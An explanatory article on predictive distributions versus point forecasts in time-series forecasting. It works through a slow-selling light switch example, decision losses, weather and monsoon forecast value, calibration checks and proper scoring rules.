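# Full predictive distributions and point forecasts in time-series forecasting, and the decisions that use them

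## What is a predictive distribution, and how does it differ from a point forecast?

A time series is a record of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a shop's daily sales of one product, a grid's hourly electricity load, or the daily return on a portfolio of shares. Forecasters use that record, and whatever else they know, to predict future values. Often they produce a point forecast, which is a single predicted value. A predictive distribution instead assigns probabilities to all the values the quantity could take. For example, a 30% chance of rain tomorrow is a predictive distribution with only two outcomes, rain and no rain.

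Most firms work with point forecasts, according to *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, the statistician Tilmann Gneiting (2009) wrote that forecasts "ought to be probabilistic in nature", though he granted that people still need single numbers because of market rules, reporting requirements, tradition and decision-making. The argument for distributions is that a decision usually depends on how bad the bad cases are and how often they happen, as well as on the centre of the possible outcomes. If so, a forecaster who reports only the centre leaves out information the decision-maker needs, and better distributions ought to lead to better decisions.

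### One item's daily demand

Take a shop that stocks a slow-selling item, perhaps a particular light switch. On most days it sells none or one. Now and then a builder walks in and wants ten. Suppose the predictive distribution for tomorrow's demand is this:

| Units demanded | Probability | Probability of this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
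| 3 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Several numbers could serve as the point forecast for tomorrow. The mode, or most probable value, is 0. The median, or middle value of the distribution, is 1. The mean is 0×0.40 + 1×0.20 + 2×0.15 + 3×0.10 + 5×0.10 + 10×0.05 = 1.8, although demand can only be a whole number. A manager who wants to avoid running out might use 5, the smallest number that demand has at least a 90% chance of not exceeding.

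All four are valid answers, which can confuse users. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who note that users sometimes presume a forecaster has reported a mean, but a forecaster who hasn't been told what "best prediction" means may report a median, a mode or some other quantile. Which number to ask for depends on how errors are penalized (squared error leads to the mean, absolute error to the median). None of the four is an order quantity. In the textbook's example, a firm sensibly forecasts sales of 100,000 units, sets its sales staff a target of 110,000 and orders 120,000 from the manufacturer.

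Two products can have the same mean demand but very different distributions of demand. *Count data and intermittent demand*, another chapter of the same textbook, compares a product that sells one unit every ten weeks with one that sells ten units once every hundred weeks. Both average 0.1 units a week, but a shop would need to stock them very differently.

The right-hand column of the table is the cumulative distribution function, F(y), which gives the probability that demand is y or less. The quantile at level q is the smallest value y for which F(y) is at least q. The 0.9 quantile of this item is 5 units, since F(3) = 0.85 is too low and F(5) = 0.95 is high enough. Because demand comes in whole units, F(y) skips from below 0.9 to above it, which is why the definition uses the smallest value that reaches the level. The 0.95 quantile is also 5.

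A prediction interval is a range between two quantiles that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. For example, the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles bound an 80% interval. For the light switch, that interval runs from 0 to 5 and contains 95% of the probability, again because sales come in whole units. For fast sellers, the probability inside the interval is much closer to the stated one. In *Choice under uncertainty*, a forecast of 500 units with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 gives a 95% interval of 460.8 to 539.2, if the errors follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution.

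A prediction interval describes uncertainty about a future value, such as tomorrow's demand. People often confuse it with a confidence interval, which describes uncertainty about a parameter such as the mean. With 400 independent days of records, the shop could estimate with 95% confidence that the item's mean daily demand is between about 1.56 and 2.04. Demand on a single day would still usually fall between 0 and 5, and would sometimes reach 10.

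### From one day to several

The horizon is the number of future time steps being forecast. A shop that reorders once a week might need a horizon of seven days, and each of those days has its own predictive distribution. The distribution for one step taken alone is called a marginal distribution.

For simplicity, the light switch has the same marginal distribution every day, but the distributions for real products often change from day to day. *A simple example*, also from the textbook, charts daily sales of one product in one store, with a separate distribution for each of the next seven days. Expected sales rise towards the weekend and the distributions widen. Uncertainty also usually grows as forecasts look further ahead. For a simulated weekly series in the same chapter, with demand mostly in the low thousands, the standard deviation of the forecast error was about 467 units one week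 ahead, 480 two weeks ahead and 504 three weeks ahead.

The joint distribution assigns probabilities to whole sequences of future values, such as "none on Monday, none on Tuesday, ten on Wednesday", so it also describes how the values move together. A sample path is one such sequence drawn from the joint distribution. Seven marginals are not enough to determine the joint distribution, because they don't show whether the ten-unit days tend to come in clusters. *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead* (2022), a Minimize Regret blog post, recommends asking before forecasting whether the problem concerns one period or several, because the marginal is enough for a single period.

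### Four forms of forecast

Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, sort forecasts into four forms. For the light switch over the next three days, they look like this:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Point forecast | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 |
| Quantile forecast (levels 0.1, 0.5, 0.9) | 0, 1 and 5 on each day |
| Parametric forecast | On each day, a negative binomial distribution with mean 1.8 and variance 5.96 |
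| Sample paths | (0, 0, 3), (1, 0, 10), (0, 2, 0) and so on |

A point forecast carries no information about uncertainty. A forecaster can estimate the uncertainty separately, for instance from the size of past errors.

A quantile forecast needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it doesn't show how far values can fall outside its lowest and highest quantiles. The ten-unit day occurs one day in twenty, yet it can't be inferred from the quantiles 0, 1 and 5. Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn against extrapolating a forecast with levels from 0.1 to 0.9 to the 1st or 99th percentile.

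A parametric forecast consists of a family of distributions and the few parameters that pick out one member. The choice of family matters a lot here. The negative binomial, a standard choice for counts, has one parameter for the mean and another for the spread. With the item's own mean and variance, it puts the chance of a zero day at 39% and the 0.9 quantile at 5, both very accurate. But it puts the chance of selling ten or more at under 2%, when the true figure is 5%. The Poisson distribution has only one parameter, and with the item's mean of 1.8 it puts that chance at 1 in 50,000. A normal distribution with the right mean and variance gives a 23% chance of negative demand.

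Sample paths are the most informative form. With a thousand of them, a forecaster can count how often any event occurs, including events that span several days, and compute quantiles or means for each day. Building paths from daily marginals requires an extra assumption about how the days are related.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed time-series foundation models, which are pretrained on many series and can forecast a new one without further training. Two-thirds of them produced only point or parametric forecasts. Those models did not necessarily have less information than models that produce samples. In *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, a review of weather models, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out that a single best estimate and a set of samples can rest on the same information and differ only in what the forecaster chooses to extract from it.

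### Why the central line is smoother than any real future

The light switch's daily means for next week form a flat line at 1.8, and its daily medians form a flat line at 1. Actual sales would almost never follow either line. If the days are independent, the chance that the shop sells exactly one unit on each of the seven days is 0.2^7, or about 1 in 78,000. The chance of at least one day with no sales is 97%, and the chance of at least one ten-unit day is 30%. Even the most probable week, seven days of no sales, occurs only about once in 600 weeks.

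A line of forecast means or medians summarizes each day separately and is not itself a sample path from the joint distribution. Spikes fall on different days in different sample paths, so averaging across paths flattens them. In *A simple example*, the forecaster has fifty weeks of jagged demand history and forecasts 2,752 units for each of the next ten weeks. The flat forecast is correct, though readers tend to expect it to fluctuate as the history does. The fluctuations are mostly noise, and a forecaster who cannot predict the noise should leave it out of the central line.

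The same effect occurs on a far larger scale in weather forecasting. Beucler and colleagues explain that developers train many AI weather models to minimise squared or absolute error, which pushes the forecasts towards the mean or median of the possible futures. If a sharp front could lie in either of two places, a model that draws it in the wrong one is penalised both for missing the real front and for predicting one that isn't there, so a blurred front scores better. Blurring helps keep forecasts stable over many days, but it also smooths out extremes, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know about storm risk.

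Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) proved in *Expectations vs. Realities* that the smoothness is unavoidable. They split the variance of a future value into the part that the past explains and the part that it doesn't. Whenever the unexplained part is above zero, the single-valued forecasts with the lowest squared error vary less than the outcomes do. In their simulated system, the unexplained share of the variance was 5% at 20 steps ahead and 87% at 200.

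The light switch is an extreme case because its forecast is 1.8 every day and has no spread. The expected squared error of that forecast is 5.96, the variance of demand. Drawing each day's forecast at random from the table would match the spread of demand exactly but double the expected squared error to 11.92.

The increase in error need not be so large. Across nine real datasets, Green and colleagues found that accepting up to 5% more squared error typically brought the spread of the forecasts about 17% closer to that of the outcomes. However, their measure pools all the forecasts, so a good score does not mean that any particular forecast is a plausible path.

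### Randomness in the world and ignorance of the right model

So far we have assumed that the table of probabilities is correct, but a real shop would have to estimate it and could get it wrong. Uncertainty about the table is different from uncertainty about the outcome. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions that both have the possible answers "head" and "tail": how a coin will land, and what the Swahili word "kichwa" means. Someone might be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can answer only the second. Statisticians call uncertainty about the coin aleatoric and uncertainty about the word epistemic.

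A predictive distribution should reflect both. The way to do this is to average over the candidate models, weighting each by how credible it is given the data. Suppose the shop cannot tell whether the light switch is a quiet product or a busy one, and gives each possibility a probability of one half:

| Units demanded | Quiet | Busy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
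| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The average of the two models' distributions is the distribution from the start of the section. Of its variance of 5.96, 5.06 comes from day-to-day randomness and is the average of the variances within each model. The other 0.90 comes from not knowing which model is right and is the variance between their means, 0.85 and 2.75. A manager who used only the quiet model, ignoring the chance that the other is right, would put the 0.9 quantile at 2 instead of 5 and would treat a ten-unit order as impossible.

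The same sum holds in general, and *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (Chen and Yu, 2026) uses it to study the output of a working wind turbine. With more training records, the models agreed more closely about average power. Giving the models current and recent wind speed as well as past power reduced the estimated randomness by about 63% in one set of neural networks. "Randomness" here means whatever the forecaster's inputs leave unexplained, so a shop that phoned the builder each morning would face less of it.

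Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. In Chen and Yu's synthetic tests, models sometimes agreed closely on an average that was wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that someone who must decide now may not care which kind of uncertainty they face. The distinction matters more to someone who can wait or gather more information.

Prediction intervals are too narrow when they leave out what the forecaster doesn't know. In a post that appeared on R-bloggers as *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), the statistician Rob Hyndman listed four sources of uncertainty: the random error, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process that produced the past will continue. He had found that nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models, a widely used family, might contain the outcome only 71% to 87% of the time. But *Choice under uncertainty* describes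 it as somewhat surprising that prediction intervals in the M5 competition, a large contest in forecasting retail sales, contained the outcome as often as they were supposed to.

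## When is a single number enough for a decision?

To choose between actions using a forecast, a decision-maker needs a loss function L(a, y), which measures how bad action a is when the outcome is y. The expected loss of an action is its average loss over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In decision theory, the recommended action is the one with the lowest expected loss, which Gneiting calls the Bayes act. This rule suits decisions that are repeated many times. It also suits a one-off decision if the loss function already counts a ruinous outcome as worse than the money lost.

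The calculation uses the whole predictive distribution. A single number is enough if it always leads to the same action as the distribution would, and that depends on the loss function.

### Each loss has its own best number

The simplest action is to announce a forecast and pay for its error. Here are the expected losses of four forecasts for the light switch, whose median demand is 1, mean 1.8 and 0.9 quantile 5:

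| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error | Expected pinball loss at level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 9.20 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 6.60 | 1.12 |
| 1.8 | 1.76 | 5.96 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 3.70 | 16.20 | 0.57 |

Each column has a different winner, and the forecaster's beliefs are the same in all three.

The mean minimises expected squared error because the expected squared error of a forecast x equals the variance of the outcome plus (x − mean)². The variance, 5.96 here, is the same for every forecast. A forecast of 1 adds 0.8² = 0.64 to it, and a forecast of 1.8, the mean, adds nothing.

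For absolute error, the best forecast is the median. Raising the forecast by one unit, from x to x + 1, increases the error by one if demand is x or less, which has probability F(x), and reduces it by one if demand is higher. The expected error therefore falls as long as F(x) is below one half. For the light switch, F(0) is 0.40, so moving from 0 to 1 cuts the expected error by 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. F(1) is 0.60, so moving from 1 to 2 would add the 0.20 back.

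Pinball loss is a lopsided absolute error. At level q, each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast adds q to the loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 1 − q. At level 0.9, forecasting one unit too low therefore adds nine times as much loss as forecasting one unit too high. Let F(x) be the probability that the outcome is at most x. Raising the forecast slightly from x adds (1 − q)F(x) per unit to the expected loss and removes q(1 − F(x)), so it lowers the expected loss while F(x) is below q. The expected loss is therefore minimized at the smallest x for which F(x) is at least q, which is the quantile at level q.

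### Scoring the number that was asked for

Organisations often ask for a forecast and choose the error measure afterwards. To show the problem with this, Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared four forecasters. The statistician knew the process that generated the values and forecast the true mean each day. The optimist always forecast 5, and the pessimist always forecast 0.05. Mr. Bayes also knew the process, but he knew the error measure in advance and forecast the number that minimised the expected error under that measure.

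| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error (error ÷ forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The pessimist, who ignored the data, had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, and the optimist had the lowest relative error. The statistician had the right distribution but reported its mean. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median, which in this process is less than half the mean.

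Gneiting's remedy is to tell forecasters either the error measure or the property of the distribution they should report, and to make sure the two match. He calls an error measure a scoring function, and says it is consistent for a property, such as the mean, if reporting the true value of that property always gives the lowest expected score. It is strictly consistent if every other report gives a higher expected score. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean (when the variance is finite), and pinball loss is strictly consistent for the quantile at its chosen level.

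A property is elicitable if at least one strictly consistent scoring function exists for it. Means and quantiles are elicitable, but variance and expected shortfall, a common measure of financial risk, are not, because they fail a necessary condition. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable property, any mixture of them must have that value too. A product certain to sell nothing and a product certain to sell ten units both have zero variance in sales, but a fifty-fifty mixture of the two distributions has a variance of 25. So no scoring function that compares a single reported number with the outcome will reliably reward the true variance.

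The mismatch matters in practice, for example with absolute percentage error, which 44% to 52% of respondents used in three business surveys that Gneiting cites, published between 1995 and 2007. This measure tends to reward forecasts far below both the mean and the median, because an error of a given size counts for more when the outcome is small. For the light switch, it would be undefined on the 40% of days with no sales. Gneiting also describes a plan by the US Census Bureau to judge its population estimates by squared error and absolute percentage error, among other measures, although no single set of estimates could be best on both.

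Sometimes nobody has decided what the forecast is for. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2021) reports that the Australian Bureau of Meteorology asked its forecasters for a daily maximum temperature without saying which point of the distribution it wanted. A team there chose a loss function based on which errors the public seemed to mind. They judged five errors of 1°C to be better than four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. They also judged an error of 9°C plus a perfect forecast to be better than errors of 8°C and 4°C. Absolute error reverses the first ranking, and squared error reverses the second, with means of 40.5 and 40. The team chose Huber loss, which agrees with both judgments. It is quadratic for errors up to a set size (here 3°C) and linear beyond that. For the light switch, Huber loss with a changeover at three units would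 give a forecast of about 1.47, between the median and the mean.

### When the mean is all a planner needs

The strongest argument for point forecasts concerns actions other than the forecast itself, and it goes back to the economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil in the 1950s. Under certain conditions, a planner who treats every uncertain quantity as if it were sure to equal its mean chooses the same action as one who uses the full distribution. Economists call this certainty equivalence. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) gives the conditions as a linear model, a quadratic loss and disturbances that add to the outcome.

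Suppose the shop has 2 light switches, would like to have 6 at the end of tomorrow, and can order a units for immediate delivery. (Allow fractional orders, and treat unmet demand as negative stock.) Its loss is the squared gap between final stock and 6, plus a², because large orders are a nuisance. With demand D the loss is (a − 4 − D)² + a², and its expected value is

(a − 5.8)² + a² + 5.96.

The best order is 2.9. A manager who assumed that demand would be 1.8 would minimise (a − 5.8)² + a² and order the same amount. The rest of the distribution affects only the constant 5.96, which does not depend on the order.

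The same cancellation works over many periods. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) explains that the future cost at each step contains a term linear in the disturbance, which averages to zero when the disturbance has mean zero, and a squared term that doesn't involve the action. In *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, Theil (1957) concentrated on the first action of a multi-period plan, since the planner has to take that action now. By the next period, the planner will have new forecasts to use.

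This splits the problem into two steps, which Hansen and Sargent describe in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*. The planner optimises as if the future were known, then substitutes the best forecasts for the unknown values. The steps can stay separate even if the planner distrusts the model and wants a rule that is robust to its errors, and only the forecasting step changes.

Even here, the mean is enough to choose the order but not to calculate the expected loss, which is 22.78, including the 5.96. The mean is also not enough to calculate the value of better information. If the manager could learn tomorrow's demand before ordering, the expected loss would fall to 19.80, a saving of 2.98, or half the variance. This agrees with a general result in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (2026). When the best action is a linear function of the uncertain cost, the expected saving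 from perfect foresight is half the absolute value of the covariance between the two.

The conditions under which a single number is enough are demanding, and relaxing any of them can change the best decision. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* describes a classic exception, which William Brainard published in 1967. Suppose a central bank wants to move inflation by one point, and each unit of its policy instrument moves it by one point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under certainty equivalence, the bank would use one unit. But uncertainty about the outcome grows with the size of the action, so the expected squared miss from using u units is (u − 1)² + 0.25u². This is lowest at 0.8 units, so the bank should do less than certainty equivalence implies. With several uncertain and correlated effects, the best action could be larger or smaller than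 the certainty-equivalent one.

When the loss is not quadratic, using the mean can lead to a much larger loss than necessary. *Certainty equivalence*, a set of online lecture notes, gives a two-action example in which an uncertain quantity is nearly always −1 but very rarely enormous, so its mean is 0. Acting as if the quantity were 0 leads to almost three times the loss of the best action.

### Lopsided costs and shared limits

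Quadratic loss usually describes stocking decisions poorly. Suppose the shop loses 9 for each light switch it is short and 1 for each one left over. This loss is ten times the pinball loss at level 0.9, so the shop should stock the 0.9 quantile of its forecast, which is 5 units, at an expected cost of 5.70. Stocking 2, the mean rounded to a whole number, would have an expected cost of 8.20. Choosing stock under such a loss is the newsvendor problem of inventory theory.

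A single number is still enough here if the shop's costs are fixed and the forecaster knows them. The forecaster can then send the 0.9 quantile instead of the mean. One advantage is that a model can learn a single quantile directly by minimising pinball loss, without having to get the rest of the distribution right. For example, the negative binomial forecast for the light switch badly understated the chance of a ten-unit day, but its 0.9 quantile was still 5.

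Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, give a careful account of where these shortcuts end. They start by extending the case for the mean. It is enough for every loss of the form

φ(y) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(y − a),

where φ is a strictly convex (bowl-shaped) function. These are called Bregman losses, and φ(y) = y² gives squared error. Apart from a term that doesn't involve the action, the outcome y enters only in a straight line, so averaging over the distribution leaves only its mean. Adding a constraint makes no difference. If several actions have to add up to a fixed total, the best ones still depend only on the means.

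With lopsided costs, the mean is no longer enough. Hu and Kang consider two stores with independent demand averaging 40 and 60 units, and only 85 units to share between them. A unit short costs 9 at the first store and 1.5 at the second, and a unit left over costs 1 at either. They keep the means fixed and change the spread:

| Standard deviation of demand (store 1, store 2) | Best allocation (store 1, store 2) |
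|---|---|
| 20, 10 | 51.1, 33.9 |
| 6.7, 30 | 45.9, 39.1 |

A rule that uses only the means must give the same answer in both rows, so it is wrong in at least one. In the first row, subtracting 7.5 from each mean to bring the total to 85 costs 35% more than the best allocation. Splitting the stock equally, with no forecast, costs only 6% more.

A single quantile per store is also not enough when the stores share limited stock. With unlimited stock, each store would need only one number, the 0.9 quantile for the first and the 0.6 quantile for the second. With 85 units to share, the best allocation gives the first store roughly its 0.75 quantile in the first row and its 0.82 quantile in the second row. The right level depends on the shape of both distributions, so a forecaster can't know which quantile to send without working out the whole allocation.

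Hu and Kang also compared a mean and a quantile from the same predictive distribution on real data, using 28 successive quarterly forecasts of overnight trips to 76 Australian regions. When the loss weighted shortfalls four times as heavily as surpluses, the 0.8 quantile had an average loss of 1.67 against 2.61 for the mean, and its loss was lower in all 28 quarters. The mean had the lower average squared error, 1.31 against 1.49, but it did better in only 19 quarters, and the interval for the difference just includes zero. The study covers one dataset, and the quantile was expected to do better on the loss it was designed for. But the results show that the choice of number can matter a lot when the forecasting model stays the same.

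### One forecast for many users

A weather service can't ask each of its millions of users about their costs, as a forecaster serving one shop can. The cost–loss model is the standard way to study this problem. A user can pay C to protect against an event, or do nothing and lose L if it happens. If the probability of the event is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so the user should protect when p exceeds C/L. With C = 10 and L = 100, the threshold is 0.1.

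Suppose a ten-unit day would cost our shop 100 in lost goodwill, and keeping a reserve box would cost 10. The chance of such a day is 0.05, so the shop shouldn't keep the box. A rival with the same forecast that would lose 400 should keep one, because for it the box is worth buying whenever the chance is above 0.025. A point forecast of 1.8, or of 1, can't help either shop decide, and no single yes/no forecast could lead both to the right decision.

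For a yes-or-no event such as rain, a single probability is the whole predictive distribution. Users need that probability before anyone rounds it to 0 or 1.

A yes/no forecast has value only for users whose C/L lies between how often the event follows a "no" and how often it follows a "yes". Without a forecast, a user knows only how often the event happens in the long run, and so either always protects or never does. Someone who would always protect gains only if the event follows a "no" less often than C/L, because only then are they better off not protecting after a "no". Someone who would never protect gains only if the event follows a "yes" more often than C/L.

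Relative economic value is the saving from using a forecast instead of only the event's long-run frequency, divided by the saving from a perfect forecast. Suppose protection costs C = 10 a day, an unprotected event causes a loss of L = 100, and the event happens on one day in ten. Always protecting and never protecting both cost an average of 10 a day. A perfect forecast would cut this to 1, because the user would pay for protection on only one day in ten. A forecast that cuts the average cost to 4 has a value of 6/9, or 0.67.

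Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, measured this for Aardvark Weather, an AI model that turns raw observations into a single forecast. They converted it into an ensemble of 49 forecasts, which differ because of random changes inside the model, and used the share of forecasts in which an event occurred as its probability. The events were values of temperature, wind and pressure above the local 90th percentile or below the 10th. One day ahead, the single forecast had value for users with C/L between about 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble had value for those between 0.01 and 0.89. The ensemble therefore also helped users with very cheap protection against large losses, and users whose protection costs nearly as much as the damage. Ten days ahead, the single forecast's highest value for any user had fallen to 0.07, while the ensemble's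 was 0.32.

Not all of that gain comes from the switch to probabilities, because the extra training that produced the ensemble also made its average forecast more accurate, by 8% one day ahead and 11% overall. Comparing the ensemble's probabilities with a yes/no forecast made from the same ensemble would have been a fairer test of the format. The gain was also much less consistent for strong winds at weather stations than for temperatures there. One day ahead, the ensemble had value for those winds at C/L from 0.04 to 0.25 and the single forecast from 0.08 to 0.28, so a few users were better off with the single forecast. By day seven, neither had any value for those winds.

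### Thirty-eight million farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts of the start of the monsoon to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The start matters because farmers who plant after a first burst of rain may lose their crops if a long dry spell follows. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and the theory behind it. The farmers differ in ways that a forecaster can't observe, such as whether they have irrigation, drought-tolerant seed or a relative with a job in town.

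Their first proposition is that if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, every farmer does at least as well on average with the probabilities as with a yes/no message made from them. The proof applies a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. A farmer who sees the probability can choose the best action for each value, while one who sees only the message has to act the same way for all the values that produce it. The first farmer could always make the same choices as the second, so seeing the probability can't make the average result worse.

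Suppose the chance of a damaging dry spell is 10%, 30% or 60%, equally often, and the forecaster announces "dry spell" only when the chance is over 50%. Planting into a dry spell costs a farmer 100, and waiting costs her 25. If she hears only whether a dry spell is forecast, she plants in the first two cases and waits in the third, at an average cost of (10 + 30 + 25)/3 = 21.7. If she is given the probabilities, she also waits at 30%, and the average cost falls to 20. A neighbour for whom waiting costs 50 would make the same choices with either forecast, and so gains nothing from the probabilities.

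The proposition is sound but limited. It compares probabilities with a cruder version of the same forecast, so a different, more skilful yes/no forecast could still be better. The benefit is an average over many seasons. The model also assumes that farmers understand the probabilities, use them to choose what is best for themselves, and don't affect one another's payoffs. The last assumption could fail if a good forecast led everyone to plant the same crop, lowering its price.

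The probabilities must be calibrated. If the forecaster in the example announced 30%, 40% and 60% when the true chances were 10%, 30% and 60%, the first farmer would wait every time, at a cost of 25, and would have done better with the yes/no message. This is a practical concern, because Aitken and colleagues found that the raw probabilities from NeuralGCM, the Google weather model they used, were overconfident.

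According to a second proposition, if some farmers take the forecast at face value and drop their own beliefs, calibration isn't enough to ensure that farmers are better off with the forecast than with none. The forecast also has to include what they already know. In one area of central India, historical records alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon will start in the week after June 26, but a farmer who can see that the rains haven't come yet should put the chance at 42%. The 9% is accurate as an average over all years, including the many in which the monsoon has already started by June 26, but a farmer who replaced 42% with 9% would be worse informed.

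The researchers therefore built a statistical model that updates the historical odds each week that the rains fail to arrive, and combined it with two AI weather models. The combination beat the updated odds at every lead time up to four weeks in tests on 2000–2024, whereas the AI models alone did not reliably beat them more than a week ahead. In 7 of the 28 areas that received forecasts, however, the first one came too late to help, because the rains had already started by the researchers' definition.

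A farmer's loss may also differ from lost income. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a farmer who earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, or 81 and 16 with insurance. Droughts come one year in ten, and the farmer is risk-averse, valuing income by its square root. Without a forecast, the farmer does better uninsured, with an average income of 90 and an average utility of 9.0. If a forecast warns of a 50% chance of drought in one year out of five and correctly rules out drought in the others, the farmer buys insurance only in the years with a warning. Average utility rises to 9.3, but average income falls to 89.7, so the forecast would appear harmful in a study that measured only income.

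## How can one tell whether a predictive distribution is good?

Judging a forecaster's predictive distributions requires looking at many distributions and outcomes together, because nobody sees the true distribution for a given day, only one outcome drawn from it. If the shop forecasts sales of 1.8 light switches and sells 3, the forecast was off by 1.2, but a full distribution can't be subtracted from the sales figure in this way. The distribution gave 3 units a probability of 0.10, so such days should occur about one day in ten, and this could be one of them. Selling ten units wouldn't refute the forecast either.

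The number of outcomes needed to judge a predictive distribution depends on what is being checked. Even if a forecaster's 80% intervals are exactly right, the share of outcomes inside them over 100 independent days will typically miss 80% by about four percentage points through luck. Checking extreme quantiles takes far more data. The outcome should exceed a correct 0.99 quantile one time in a hundred, but there is a 37% chance that this never happens in 100 independent days, and the record then looks the same as it would for a quantile that is much too high. Outcomes on neighbouring days also tend to be similar, so 100 real days carry less information than 100 independent ones.

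### As sharp as calibration allows

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed judging forecasters by how sharp their distributions are, subject to calibration. Calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and how often the events happen, so measuring it requires outcomes. Sharpness is how concentrated the distributions are, which one can measure from the forecasts alone, for example as the average width of the 80% intervals.

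Calibration has to come first, because any forecaster can narrow an interval at will, but it isn't enough. Suppose half of the shop's days are quiet and half are busy, with the two demand tables used earlier for the two possible models of the light switch. One forecaster can't tell the days apart and issues the averaged table every morning. Another gets a call from the builder and issues the quiet or busy table as appropriate. Both are calibrated, but the first forecaster's range between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles is 0 to 5 every day, while the second's is 0 to 2 on quiet days.

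Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) explain this with the extreme case of a forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution, whatever the latest data. Such a forecast would be reliable but would never help a manager decide which day to stock up for.

### Counting hits

The simplest check of calibration is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval or at or below a quantile. If 80% intervals contain only 60% of the outcomes, the forecaster is overconfident. If they contain 95%, the forecaster is underconfident. To summarize calibration across several levels, researchers often use the probabilistic calibration error. For each of the levels 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, they take the gap between the level and the share of outcomes at or below that quantile, then average the nine gaps. A perfect score is 0 and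 the worst possible is 0.5.

This measure is misleading for products that sell slowly. The 0.1 quantile of the light switch is 0, and demand is at or below 0 on 40% of days, so the gap at that level is 0.30 even though the forecast is exactly right. Over all nine levels, the true distribution has a calibration error of 0.094. An error that would suggest a poor forecast of electricity load may therefore not suggest a poor forecast of light switch demand.

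A fuller check uses the probability integral transform, or PIT, which is the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome, F(y). If the forecasts are right and the quantity is continuous, 30% of outcomes fall at or below their forecast's 0.3 quantile and so have an F(y) of at most 0.3. The same holds for every other level, so a histogram of many PIT values should be flat. A U shape means too many outcomes land in the tails, so the distributions are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means the forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

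For whole-number demand, forecasters can restore the flat shape by drawing a random value between the cumulative probability just below the outcome and the cumulative probability at the outcome. For a sale of 3 light switches, the value falls between 0.75 and 0.85. If a manager uses only the quiet table although demand follows the averaged one, the top bar of a ten-bar histogram would hold 25% of the days instead of 10%, because every sale of 5 or 10 units lands there. Each of the seven lowest bars would hold 8%.

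The forecaster who gets the builder's call and the one who doesn't can both have flat histograms. A histogram can also be flat because errors cancel, for example when intervals are too wide in summer and too narrow in winter.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule S(F, y) assigns a number to a predictive distribution F once the outcome y is known. When lower scores are better, the rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution, whatever that distribution is. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected score. Proper scoring rules are the counterpart for distributions of consistent scoring functions for point forecasts. According to *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014), proper scores assess calibration and sharpness at the same time.

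Improper scores are easy to invent. Suppose the shop pays its forecaster in proportion to the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who reports the true table has an expected payment of 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.05² = 0.245. One who falsely claims to be certain of no sales has a higher expected payment, 0.40.

Taking the logarithm fixes this. The log score is strictly proper and equals −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability, or for a continuous quantity the probability density, that the forecast gave to the outcome y. If the shop sells 3, the light switch forecast scores −ln 0.10 = 2.30.

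The log score depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the exact outcome, and it is infinite if that probability was zero. On a ten-unit day the true table scores 3.00, and the negative binomial distribution fitted earlier scores 5.22 because it gave exactly ten units a probability of only 0.005. The quiet table scores infinity because it gave ten units no probability at all. The log score also needs a probability or density at every point, so a forecaster who has only samples or a few quantiles must first assume a shape for the distribution between and beyond them.

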